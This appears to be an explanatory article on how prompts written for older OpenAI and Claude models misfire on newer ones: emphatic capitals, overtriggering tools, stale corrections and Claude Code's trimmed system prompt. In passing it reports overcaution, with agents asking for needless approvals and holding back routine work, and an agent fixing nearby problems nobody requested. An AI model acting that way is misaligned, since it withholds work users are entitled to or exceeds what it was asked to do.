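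OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* addresses a different set of habits. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to whatever it reads, including AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and "skills", instruction files for particular kinds of work. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make the model pause before the work is finished. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files, as it did for the CareFlow prompt, although here the developer may not have written the text.

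Astra is also more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI suggests telling it not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". This is almost the opposite of what Cursor had told Codex. The same instruction could be too strong for a later model that persists without encouragement. Astra also tends to test code too much on small tasks, so OpenAI suggests telling it that once the required checks pass, it should test further only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it.

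Some of OpenAI's newest advice addresses the same problem Cursor had in 2025. GPT-5.6 writes more concisely by default than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warns that a "Be concise" left over from an older prompt can make its answers too brief. OpenAI also tells developers moving to GPT-6.2 to revisit that instruction. Like the order to get the full picture, "Be concise" pushes the new model further toward something it already does, even though the instruction isn't in all caps and has no absolute words.

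## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and the words "CRITICAL: You MUST"

Anthropic's clearest warning about emphatic prompts concerns Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which it describes as "more responsive to the system prompt than previous models". As a result, it says, prompts written to reduce undertriggering "may now overtrigger", and it advises developers to "dial back any aggressive language". For example, it recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

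OpenAI attributed Cursor's excess searches to what GPT-5 did without any instruction. Anthropic's explanation is how its models respond to the prompt, which corresponds to a higher uptake in the newspaper example. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 is more active by default, and its advice for that model addresses both this default and the response to the prompt.

### From asking for more to asking for less

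The warning is newer than much of Anthropic's guide. In August 2025, Anthropic gave no advice on overtriggering. In October 2025, it advised developers moving from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 to say more in their prompts by describing the result exactly, adding phrases that encourage quality and detail, and requesting features explicitly.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). A plugin for moving code and prompts to the new model appeared in Anthropic's code repository the same day (Hu, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5 Migration Plugin*). By 10 December at the latest, the instructions Anthropic supplied with the plugin contained the warning about overtriggering. A newsletter post by prosperinai, *Official Claude Prompting*, quotes an edition of the guide in which Anthropic named only Opus 4.5. By March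 2026, Anthropic had added Opus 4.6 to the warning, along with separate advice for that model.

The March edition has six migration tips. In the second, Anthropic still recommends phrases such as "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible", while in the sixth it tells developers to reduce "anti-laziness prompting", meaning encouragement to be more thorough or use tools more. The two are compatible, since one describes the finished product and the other concerns how hard the model works on it. But "as many ... as possible" sets no upper limit, and Anthropic warns in the same guide that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and add flexibility nobody requested.

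The warning has changed little since. In a later edition, Anthropic replaces "may" with "might" and "dial back" with "soften", but keeps the passage even though it no longer lists Opus 4.5 as a current model. It tells developers to assume that advice naming a model was measured on that model, and to check it before applying it to another. They have reason to check, since the next Opus model, 4.7, makes fewer tool calls.

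### What the capitals could add

Anthropic's rewrite keeps the condition after "when". A model that followed either version literally would make the same tool calls, so the emphatic version can cause extra calls only if the model reads the condition too broadly. Anthropic doesn't explain how this happens. One plausible explanation is that the model has to judge how likely the condition is to apply, and "CRITICAL" suggests that a missed call would be much worse than an unnecessary one, so the model calls the tool even when it is less sure that the condition applies.

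Suppose the newspaper gives its assistant a second tool, which searches the paper's archive, and tells it to use the tool when a reader asks what the paper has reported. In 20 of every 100 messages, the reader is clearly asking this, and in 65 the reader clearly isn't. The other 15 are unclear, such as "Is the bridge still closed?", which may or may not be a question about the paper's coverage.

| Model and wording | Searches in the 20 clear cases | Searches in the 15 doubtful cases |
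|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain | 10 | 1 |
| Older model, emphatic | 18 | 4 |
| Newer model, plain | 20 | 5 |
| Newer model, emphatic | 20 | 12 |

In these invented figures, the capitals add eight clear cases and three doubtful ones for the older model. The newer model already handles every clear case, so the capitals can add only doubtful ones. If real models behave like this, emphasis was worth using on the older model but is mostly a drawback on the newer one.

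### The further advice for Opus 4.6

Anthropic says Opus 4.6 explores more than earlier models before it starts a task, especially at higher effort settings, and may gather extensive context "without being prompted". Anthropic's advice for developers whose prompts previously encouraged thoroughness covers much more than tone.

| Advice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Drop "CRITICAL" and "MUST" | The force; the condition stays |
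| Replace "Default to using [tool]" with "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem" | The scope; a blanket rule gains a condition |
| Remove "If in doubt, use [tool]" | The scope; doubtful cases go back to the model's judgement |
| Reduce anti-laziness prompting | Pressure that a more active default has made unnecessary |
| Lower the effort setting if the excess continues | How much the model does overall, with the prompt unchanged |

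Anthropic is more certain that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overtriggering than that "CRITICAL" does, even though the phrase has no words in capitals. It writes that emphatic prompts "may" overtrigger, but in the March and October 2026 editions it writes that this phrase "will cause overtriggering". The phrase is an explicit instruction to use the tool in doubtful cases, which capitals may only imply. In the archive example, it sends all 15 doubtful cases to the search. A developer who removes the capitals but keeps this phrase may therefore see little improvement.

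The developer also doesn't control how many cases the model treats as doubtful. An older model that was confidently wrong in most doubtful cases would have treated few of them as doubtful, so the instruction would have added only a few searches. A more careful model may treat nearly any factual question as somewhat uncertain, and the same instruction then applies to many more messages.

Some of the excess occurs regardless of how the prompt is worded. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 has a "strong predilection" for subagents, which are further instances of the model that take on part of a task. It may start them to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. If the prompt never mentioned subagents, there is no instruction to soften, and Anthropic recommends adding guidance on when to use them. A developer may have to tone down one instruction and add another in the same prompt.

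The effort setting can also make the problem harder to diagnose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defaults to high effort, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, had no effort setting. A developer who changes only the model name therefore gets both a new model and high effort. Anthropic recommends medium effort for most applications of Sonnet 4.6, and it would make sense to try that before rewriting the prompt.

### One instruction in stages

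Anthropic lists its remedies separately, so a developer can apply them one at a time. Suppose the newspaper's archive instruction was much broader at first.

| Wording | What changed | Messages it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST default to the archive search. If in doubt, use it." | Starting point | Up to 100 |
| "Default to the archive search. If in doubt, use it." | Less force | Up to 100 |
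| "Use the archive search when a reader asks what we have reported. If in doubt, use it." | A condition replaces the blanket default | 20 clear and 15 doubtful |
| "Use the archive search when a reader asks what we have reported." | No rule for doubtful cases | 20 clear, and those of the 15 that the model thinks qualify |
| The same, followed by "because your memory of our articles may be wrong or out of date" | A reason | About the same, with better grounds for exceptions |

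Softening the tone may still reduce the number of searches, because a default allows exceptions and the model may make more of them. The condition reduces searches the most, because it excludes the 65 messages unrelated to the archive.

If three of the 15 doubtful messages really need a search, the model may miss them once "If in doubt" is removed. Missed searches like these led the developer to write such a strong prompt. The reason helps because it favours a search for questions like "Is the bridge still closed?", where an old memory could be wrong. It also counts against searching when a reader has pasted the article into the message, even though that reader is clearly asking what the paper reported.

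Finally, the developer could delete the whole instruction. Anthropic says that tools which undertriggered in earlier models "are likely to trigger appropriately now", so the archive search may need no encouragement. If the model still searches too often without it, the cause is the model's default behavior, the effort setting or another part of the prompt, and rewording this line further would not have helped. Counting searches after every change is tedious, but a developer who goes straight from the first version to the fourth will learn only that the rewrite as a whole worked, as Cursor did.

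### A reason in place of "NEVER"

The last change in the table follows Anthropic's example of the text-to-speech engine that can't pronounce ellipses. The improved version still contains "never", in lower case, so it forbids ellipses in as many answers as the original did.

A rule is usually a rough stand-in for a purpose, and following the rule sometimes doesn't serve that purpose. Suppose the voice assistant can also save notes to a file. The text-to-speech engine never reads the file aloud, so an ellipsis in a saved note does no harm. A model can infer this if the prompt explains the reason for the rule. Without the reason, it would have to guess whether the author had considered saved notes when writing "NEVER."

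Using reasons this way, to find a rule's limits, goes a little further than Anthropic's claim that Claude can "generalize from the explanation". Anthropic publishes no test of it. The example was also in the guide in October 2025, before the warning about overtriggering was added. Anthropic offered it as a way to get better answers, not to stop unnecessary tool calls, though the logic carries over.

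A partial reason permits exceptions that the author doesn't want. If the newspaper also bans ellipses for house style but gives only the speech engine as its reason, the model may reasonably put them in saved notes. A reason also isn't always gentler than an order. In *Stop Yelling at Your AI*, Kessler replaces "You MUST ALWAYS include error handling" with an explanation that the user is a junior developer who will paste the code directly into production. The explanation has no capitals, but it could easily make the model add more error handling than the order did.

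Anthropic's guide now includes an instruction for a case where mistakes are serious, and it relies on stated conditions rather than capitals. Developers whose users may ask about medicines can add a block that tells Claude to base a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine on the product's label, using web search if available. Anthropic accepts the extra delay and cost. It supplies different versions for different models, and none has a capitalised "MUST" or "NEVER". Some explain that with infants and toddlers "a small error can cause real harm", while others omit this and describe the limits in more detail. One also tells Claude to give adults asking about their own medicine the standard dose as usual, presumably to keep the model from applying the rule to them.

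### Where Anthropic keeps its capitals

Other sample prompts in the same guide are much more emphatic. Anthropic writes "DO NOT use ordered lists" before giving two exceptions, and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". A sample for web design ends with "it is critical that you think outside the box!" Another, meant to stop the model from inventing answers about code, includes "you MUST read the file before answering". The model reads files through tool calls, so this looks a lot like the wording Anthropic tells developers to soften.

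Some of these samples, including the one about reading files, predate the warning. But Anthropic also wrote an emphatic prompt for Opus 4.5 itself, after finding that the model could be too conservative about exploring code and would propose fixes without reading the relevant files. The sample prompt that prosperinai reproduces as the remedy begins "ALWAYS read and understand relevant files". Opus 4.5 could therefore call some tools too often and others too rarely, and Anthropic removed capitals to address the overuse but used them to address the underuse.

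Anthropic's *Opus 4.5 Migration Guide*, the text that the plugin gives to Claude, says to soften only instructions that trigger tools and adds "Leave other uses of emphasis alone". The popular version of the advice is broader. Kessler, for example, tells developers to replace every instance of "CRITICAL", "MUST", "ALWAYS" and "NEVER".

The samples make the most sense if emphasis is harmful mainly where the model already does enough of what the instruction demands. On that view, the order to read files suited Opus 4.5 but suits Opus 4.6 less well, because the newer model explores more by itself. Taken literally, the sample makes the model reread a file it has just read, even if the user only asks for the name of a function in it. By March 2026 the "ALWAYS" sample was gone from the guide, but the "MUST" remains. Anthropic may also just not have got round to revising it.

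### A plugin that waits for complaints

A developer runs the migration plugin by asking Claude to move a codebase to Opus 4.5. Claude replaces the old model names, removes a setting that the new model doesn't support and sets the effort to high. It leaves the prompts alone unless the developer asks for changes or reports a specific problem.

If the developer complains of too many tool calls, Claude applies a short list of replacements. It removes or softens "CRITICAL:" and "REQUIRED", and changes "You MUST" to "You should", "ALWAYS do X" to "Do X", and "NEVER skip" to "Don't skip". The newspaper's old line "CRITICAL: You MUST search before EVERY answer" would become "You should search before EVERY answer". This would still apply to all 100 messages, because the list doesn't replace "EVERY" or add a condition. "You should" is also weaker than the guide's plain "Use this tool when...", so a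 model could treat it as a recommendation and start missing searches again.

Leaving a working prompt alone until something goes wrong avoids breaking instructions that the new model handles well. It would probably also leave many overtriggering prompts in place after the migration, because people seldom report unnecessary searches.

### No published trigger rates

Anthropic's guide doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 or 4.6 called a tool when prompted with "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." or with "Use this tool when...", or how an earlier model behaved with the same two sentences. The only success rate it gives for tool use is for a sample prompt that can raise parallel calling, in which the model makes several independent tool calls at once, to about 100 per cent. That figure doesn't compare emphatic wording with plain wording. Anthropic may well have internal measurements, since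 it says to treat its advice as measured on the named model, but outsiders can't tell how large the effect of emphatic wording is.

First-hand counts from developers are also hard to find. Kessler calls overly emphatic prompts the most common migration mistake he sees with Claude 4.6. He claims that if the model is told to verify everything with tools, it will call one to check what 2 + 2 equals. He provides no logs or counts, and his article promotes his own prompt templates.

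His main example also changes too much to test the effect of volume. The original prompt requires a search for "EVERY question" and at least two sources. The replacement requires a search only when the model isn't confident or the question involves recent events, lets it answer well-established facts directly, and drops the two-source rule. Kessler describes his rewrites as having the same intent at a different volume, but here he mostly changed the scope. He also kept something close to "If in doubt", because the model must still search whenever it isn't confident, though the permission to answer directly presumably offsets this.

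Kessler suggests testing a revised prompt by asking for a function that adds two numbers. If the model returns an elaborate class, he concludes that the prompt still needs toning down. But Anthropic describes overengineering as a tendency of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 themselves, so a prompt with no emphasis could also fail this test. Anthropic recommends adding an instruction to keep solutions simple.

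## Later Claude models and corrections for habits that changed

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, reversed the trend toward more active models. It took instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 but called tools less often and started fewer subagents. A prompt that a developer had just toned down for Opus 4.6 could therefore be too weak for Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 kept much the same habits. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model favours reasoning over tool calls, tends to start fewer subagents and performs well with existing Opus 4.7 prompts. Anthropic says the preference for reasoning gives better results in most cases.

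The newspaper's archive search may be an exception. After softening, its instruction was "Use the archive search when a reader asks what we have reported". If a reader asks "Is the bridge still closed?", Opus 4.6 might well search, because it tends to explore. Opus 4.8 is less likely to search, because the reader didn't literally ask what the paper had reported and the model can work out a plausible answer from memory. But it can't work out from memory that the bridge reopened last week.

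### Saying when and why to use a tool

Anthropic suggests two remedies, neither of which involves capitals. The developer can raise the effort setting, because Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more at high effort and above when it searches or writes code, or explain in the prompt why and how the model should use the tool. Raising the effort affects every message, so the newspaper would also pay for extra thinking on simple ones, such as thank-you notes.

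For the archive, the developer could write: "Search the archive when the answer depends on local events, including whether a closure or strike is still going on, because our articles are newer than your memory." This condition covers the bridge question, and the sentence explains why the model shouldn't rely on its memory. Putting "CRITICAL" in front of the old sentence might also produce more searches, but only if the model read the condition more broadly than its wording, which is less likely with a literal model.

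Some scope words are also more useful when a model reads instructions literally. Opus 4.8 doesn't silently extend an instruction from one item to the next, so Anthropic recommends stating the scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". The word "every" is accurate in that instruction, unlike in the newspaper's "before EVERY answer".

### Fewer searches at low effort

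Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, part of its most powerful line of models, in September 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort the model is less likely than Fable 5 to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. The warning doesn't cover high effort, which is the default. Two products that run the model at different effort levels may therefore need different instructions about searching.

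Sometimes the simplest fix is to raise the effort for only the affected messages. Otherwise, developers can add a paragraph supplied by Anthropic to the system prompt. It tells the model to search when a question centres on a name that it doesn't confidently recognise, or on a name from a field that changes within months, such as AI models. It also warns that "partial background is exactly what makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative". The paragraph resembles "If in doubt, use [tool]", which Anthropic tells developers to remove for Opus 4.6, but it applies only to names.

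People can easily apply advice like this to models that don't need it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Shares Power Prompts That Improve AI Results*, from September 2026, presents the search paragraph and other Fable 5.1 samples as techniques that may also help users of other models. Some of them may, but a model that already searches too much would probably search even more with this paragraph in its prompt.

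Anthropic also changed the search rules for its own chat product. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using a leaked copy for the newer one. The old prompt set one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. The new rule is "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more". The model now decides how much to search. This works if the model judges well, but the rule gives little help when a model is too confident in its memory.

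### Rules against bullet points

Developers add corrections to prompts for faults they have seen. If a newer model no longer has a fault, the correction left in the prompt can cause the opposite fault.

Earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold type in chat, so many developers added rules against formatting. Fable 5.1 uses less bold and is less likely to produce headers or lists. If the old rules stay in place, its answers can lack structure that readers need. For example, when a reader asks the newspaper for the addresses and opening hours of eight polling stations, the model may put them all in one paragraph, even though a list would be easier to use.

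Anthropic advises developers to remove such rules or replace them with one that specifies when formatting is appropriate. Under its sample rule, the model may use lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer. The model must use plain prose in personal or emotional conversations and always respect a request for minimal formatting. Anthropic still includes a long block against markdown in its general guide, but now adds that such a block can suppress necessary structure on Fable 5.1.

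Anthropic seems to have followed its own advice. The Fable 5 chat prompt that Breunig examined allowed lists only when the user asked for them or when they were "essential for clarity", and it banned bullets in reports unless the user asked for a list or ranking. The Fable 5.1 prompt allows lists when they "help with clarity". The new wording closely matches the sample in Anthropic's guide, which makes it more likely that the leaked copy is genuine.

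Breunig thinks the old rule harmed the writing of Fable 5 and Opus 5. He complains that they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. The old prompt did suggest writing lists as running text, so a model that followed it closely could produce this style. But Breunig doesn't compare answers with and without the rule, so the models might have written this way without it.

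### Orders to save findings for the end

Some earlier models gave frequent updates while they worked. Developers who found these distracting added instructions such as "hold all findings for the final response". Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5 during long tasks, especially at higher effort. Users may see nothing for several minutes, then get a final message that covers only the last step. Instructions to hold findings make users more likely to see nothing until the end.

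Anthropic tells developers to remove these lines "before adding anything". Leaving the old line in place and adding "give brief updates" would create a contradiction like those in the CareFlow prompt. If users still want more updates, the developer can ask the model for a sentence before the work starts, short notes during it and a final summary that makes sense on its own.

The model's short notes between tool calls come back in a separate part of the response, which the API leaves empty by default. Anthropic therefore recommends checking this setting before rewriting the prompt, because the prompt may already produce updates that the developer can't see.

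Opus 4.8, by contrast, gives more regular updates on long tasks, so Anthropic suggests removing instructions such as "After every 3 tool calls, summarize progress". A developer who moved from an older, quieter model to Opus 4.8 and then to Fable 5.1 might delete this line after the first move and want some version of it back after the second.

### Orders to check the work

It usually helps to ask a model to check its answer before finishing, which Anthropic says reliably catches errors, especially in coding and mathematics. Opus 5 is the exception because it checks its work well without being asked. A checking instruction kept from an older prompt can make it check too much, which adds tokens and delay.

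Anthropic doesn't explain why this happens, and the reason isn't obvious. Suppose a user asks Opus 5 to add up a list of expenses, and the prompt tells it to verify the total before answering. If the model would have checked the total once anyway, a strictly literal reading of the instruction requires nothing more. But Opus 5 apparently treats the instruction as a request for extra checking, perhaps because an explicit order suggests that the usual amount isn't enough.

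Anthropic advises developers to remove verification instructions from Opus 5 prompts "rather than rewriting them". Changing "You MUST verify your answer" to "Verify your answer" would still be redundant, because the model verifies its answers without being told. Sharing one prompt between models is difficult because an instruction that slows down Opus 5 may prevent errors on another model. A developer who uses both would need two versions or would have to accept some unnecessary checking, which might be reasonable where a wrong total would be expensive.

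### Changed uptake and changed defaults

In these three cases, the model's default behavior changed. In a case from Opus 4.8, the explanation is instead that the model follows the instruction more closely, and that instruction uses no capitals for emphasis.

Many developers who use models to review code write "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick" to avoid too many trivial comments. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 finds bugs better than earlier models but may follow these instructions more faithfully. It can investigate just as thoroughly and find a bug, but leave it out of the report because it judges the bug too minor. Precision, the share of its reports that are correct, then typically rises, but recall, the share of real bugs that it reports, may fall.

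Suppose a piece of code contains 8 serious bugs and 12 minor ones.

| Model and instruction | Serious bugs found | Serious bugs reported | Minor bugs found | Minor bugs reported | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, "only report high-severity issues" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| Newer model, same instruction | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| Newer model, "report every issue you find" | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 90% |

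In these invented figures, the newer model finds 18 bugs instead of 12 but gets a lower score. Whether it has overcomplied depends on what the developers wanted. If they care only about serious bugs, the newer model is better and the test counts the wrong thing. But they may have come to rely on the minor bugs that the older model reported anyway, in which case the instruction never described what they wanted.

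Anthropic suggests asking the model to report everything, with its confidence and estimated severity, and filtering the results in a separate step. If the model has to do both at once, the developer should define the threshold concretely, because a word like "important" leaves it unclear. Anthropic's example is to report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and to omit only pure style or naming issues.

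Deleting the instruction could bring the trivial comments back, so the right edit depends on the cause, as it did for Cursor. A developer can often find the cause by running the new model without the instruction.

| Result without the instruction | Likely reason for the excess | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| The old fault returns | The model follows the instruction further than its predecessor did | Keep an instruction, but ask for the amount actually wanted |
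| The behaviour is about right | The default has moved to where the developer wanted it | Leave the instruction out |
| The excess shrinks but doesn't disappear | The default has moved past that point | Leave the instruction out and ask for the opposite |

How closely a model follows an instruction and what it does without one can both change at once, which makes test results harder to interpret. Testing at the effort setting the product will use also helps, since Fable 5.1 may search enough at high effort but too little at low effort.

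Breunig gives a plausible reason why defaults so often move in the direction of old corrections. He thinks Anthropic trains each new generation to avoid many of the faults mentioned in its system prompts, which makes the instructions unnecessary. The complaints that lead a developer to write a correction probably reach Anthropic too. If Anthropic fixes the fault in training and the developer's prompt still corrects for it, the new model gets the correction twice.

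Breunig infers this from changes in the prompts for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Anthropic may have dropped some instructions for other reasons. For example, Anthropic deleted a passage for Fable 5.1 that told Claude never to ask a person to keep talking. Breunig suspects that the passage may have led to abrupt endings, which would be overcompliance, but he also considers that it may have reduced use of the product.

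Faults can also come back. Breunig notes that Anthropic had to tell Claude again to avoid words such as "honestly". A developer who deletes a correction should therefore keep a copy of it and of the questions that exposed the fault, and try those questions on each new model.

Much of this trouble comes from instructions that only ask for more or less of something. "Use fewer bullet points" is useful only while the model uses too many. "Use a list when the reader has to compare several items" describes the desired result, so it stays correct if the model's default changes. A model that already does this may not need the instruction.

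An instruction against a default can fail even when the default hasn't changed. Opus 4.8 tends to design web pages with cream backgrounds and terracotta accents. Anthropic found that telling it "don't use cream" tends to make it switch to another fixed set of colours rather than vary them. A developer who wants a particular look has to describe it, or have the model propose several designs and let the user choose.

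### Fable 5.2 and caution that builds up

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes a section on reviewing instructions written for earlier models, for developers who carry over a system prompt, skills or a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic released both of those models in September 2026, so a prompt can need review after about two months.

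Corrections can quickly become outdated. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixed problems near the requested code change that nobody had asked it to fix. Anthropic supplied an instruction to leave such problems alone and report them as follow-ups, and said that unrequested additions then dropped substantially with no measurable change in task success. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists nearly the opposite complaint, that a coding agent may report nearby problems without fixing them, and advises telling the model who owns the code. An instruction from September to report problems without fixing them would presumably make this newer problem worse.

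Claude models' use of subagents has shifted more than once. Opus 4.6 started too many, and Opus 4.8 started fewer. Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Fable 5.2 may start more subagents than a task needs. An instruction to limit subagents may therefore become unnecessary with one model and useful again with a later one, all within a year.

Another section of the Fable 5.2 guide, "Keep caution from piling up", addresses agents that ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. Instructions can accumulate outside the system prompt, and some of Anthropic's fixes for this model involve deleting lines from the notes and rules that agents keep. Suppose the newspaper's agent has separate notes to ask before publishing, to ask before changing a headline, and to be careful with anything readers can see. Each note is sensible, but together they may lead the agent to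 ask permission before correcting a spelling mistake.

A cautious rule can prevent the approval it is meant to protect. For agents that handle financial records, Anthropic offers a prompt block that forbids Claude to send a payment itself, even after a person says they have approved it. In some products, however, Claude has to call the payment tool to show a person the request for approval, and the block forbids that call. Anthropic recommends either adding a separate tool that only requests the payment, or leaving out the two sentences that cause the conflict and requiring a person to approve each call.

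Fable 5.2 also barely follows some instructions. At high effort and above, it thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. Anthropic found in tests that telling it to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, yet Anthropic recommends a similar instruction for making Opus 4.8 think less often. Compliance can therefore vary by behaviour as well as by model, and a model that follows a rule about tone may ignore one about thinking. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort for easy requests, which a developer can do instead of putting the instruction in capitals. However, Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop before finishing a long task at low or medium effort.

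If developers remove an old instruction from Fable 5.2's system prompt and then resume a stored conversation, the API may reject the request, because it checks whether earlier parts of the conversation have changed. Anthropic therefore advises making such edits only in new conversations. In an existing one, the developer has to leave the outdated instruction in place and add a newer one that overrides it.

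## Claude Code and the removal of most of its system prompt

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model reads a user's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic writes the system prompt, and users add standing instructions in skills and in a file called CLAUDE.md. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that the team had removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

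Until then the prompt had grown overall, though its length went up and down as new models arrived (Breunig, 2026, *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*). The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* summarises Shihipar's account of how prompting has changed, in which early models needed short prompts full of examples and prohibitions, later ones could understand longer prompts, and the newest do better with short ones again.

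### Where the removed text went

Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. Detailed instructions on reviewing and verifying code went into skills, which Claude opens only when a task calls for them. Instructions for using tools had appeared in both the system prompt and the tools' descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed the repetition. Anthropic kept only the copy in the descriptions.

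It also cut examples, which Shihipar says confine newer models to the kinds of answer shown. He suggests making the tool itself clearer instead. For instance, Claude Code's to-do list accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", which give the model a hint about how to use the list.

The 80 per cent figure therefore overstates how much guidance Claude has lost, because during a code review Claude may still read much of what it read before. The rest of the cut consisted of rules, many of them dropped because Shihipar considered them too strict. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu published three days before Anthropic's article, Shihipar said the team wanted fewer "do not do this" instructions. He said these give Claude "a very strong impulse" and confuse it when the user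 later asks for something different.

### Rules that are right nine times in ten

When Anthropic first released Claude Code, it had to make sure the agent avoided worst cases such as deleting files, so it gave "particularly strong guidance that might not always be true". The team accepted that such rules would sometimes be wrong, because older models made more mistakes without them.

Suppose a ban on code comments gives the right result in 90 of 100 tasks. Without the ban, an older model misjudges 30 tasks and a newer one misjudges 4. If both follow the ban equally closely, each gets 10 wrong. The older model then makes 20 fewer mistakes and the newer one makes 6 more, because the newer model's own judgement is more accurate than the rule.

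Counting mistakes like this treats them all as equally bad. That is reasonable for comments but not for a rule about deleting files, where one wrong deletion could matter more than a hundred unnecessary questions.

Wu said the team reviewed the real prompt line by line and found statements that were true 90 per cent of the time, with "a real 10% of cases" where they were not. One line told Claude to always verify changes to the front end, the part of a program that users see. But someone who asks for a quick fix to a few words on a page may not want Claude to start the whole application to check it. The team revised the line to explain that testing the server alone doesn't show what users will experience, and to ask Claude to run the application after larger changes.

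Wu immediately criticized the revision too, because it doesn't define what counts as a large change and small changes may also need testing. She generally advises prompt writers to consider how a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction, then "soften the prompt" until it is accurate every time. By softening, she evidently means correcting the instruction's scope rather than its tone.

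### From no comments to comments like the neighbours'

When Breunig compared the prompts of six coding agents, he found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini all had rules against unnecessary code comments. He blames the training data for the excess comments, because public code is full of comments that programmers wrote to each other. Opus 4.5 would reason inside code comments if a developer turned its thinking off.

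Anthropic has changed its rule on code comments several times. An early version told Claude in capitals not to add any comments unless asked. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), Anthropic removed that line in September 2025, when it introduced Sonnet 4.5. But a similar rule was back in the prompt when Breunig made his comparison in February 2026. The version Shihipar quotes, which has no capitals, tells Claude to "default to writing no comments", limits any comment to "one short line max", and bans docstrings (descriptions at the top of functions) of more than one paragraph.

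The first instruction is only a default, but the other two have no exceptions. The new prompt replaces all three with "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and an instruction to match that code's naming, style and comment density.

The old rule fails in the following hypothetical case. The newspaper keeps its subscription code in one file with twelve functions. Each has a three-paragraph docstring, because another program collects the docstrings into a manual for the staff who take readers' calls. A developer asks Claude Code to add a function that calculates the refund when a reader cancels partway through a month. The newspaper's contract treats every month as having 30 days, so the function must divide by 30 even in February.

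Under the old rule, Claude writes a correct function that passes every test, but describes it in at most one line, such as "Calculate the refund for a cancelled subscription". The manual therefore doesn't mention the 30-day month, so the staff can't explain the refund to a reader who disputes it. The next developer may also take the 30 for a mistake and change it. Under the new rule, Claude sees that the twelve existing docstrings are long and writes a long one for this function too.

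The new rule wouldn't do better in every file, at least if Claude took it literally.

| File | What its readers need | Old rule | New rule, taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long docstrings that feed a manual | Another long docstring | One line at most | A long docstring |
| Simple code with no comments | No comments | No comments | No comments |
| The same, plus one strange calculation | A few lines of explanation | One line at most | No comments |
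| A pointless comment on every line | Few comments | Few or none | A comment on every line |

Shihipar's example of a justified exception is "very complex code", which may need a comment several lines long. The new instruction doesn't mention this case, so Claude has to infer that a strange calculation deserves more explanation than the code around it. An empty project has no surrounding code to match. The old rule applied one house style to everybody's code, whereas the new one refers Claude to the project, which usually contains some evidence of what the people working on it want.

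### When the user asks for documentation

A rule about comments can also conflict with a direct request. Anthropic's team read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These instructions came from a mix of the system prompt, skills and user messages.

Suppose the newspaper's developer had asked for the refund function "with documentation", while the system prompt said not to add comments. Claude could put the documentation in a separate file, decide that a docstring doesn't count as a comment, or decide that the developer's request takes priority. The developer almost certainly wants a docstring. Anthropic says Claude can generally interpret the user's intent correctly, but "must think more carefully" about the conflict before deciding what to do. OpenAI described similar extra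 reasoning when GPT-5 tried to reconcile contradictory rules.

The conflict can recur on every similar task because every request includes the system prompt. Anthropic doesn't say how much extra thinking it observed, so removing the conflict could reduce thinking by a little or a lot.

Adding "unless the user asks" resolves this conflict, and the copy of the prompt Breunig examined included those words. But the addition doesn't help when a developer doesn't mention documentation because the other twelve functions make the requirement obvious.

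### Skills written for older models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* goes further, saying that skills developed for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and "can degrade output quality". If so, old skills can do harm, whereas Shihipar's test result shows only that Claude Code could do without the removed text. Anthropic advises developers to review old instructions and consider removing them if the model performs better by default, but it publishes no comparison of performance with and without them.

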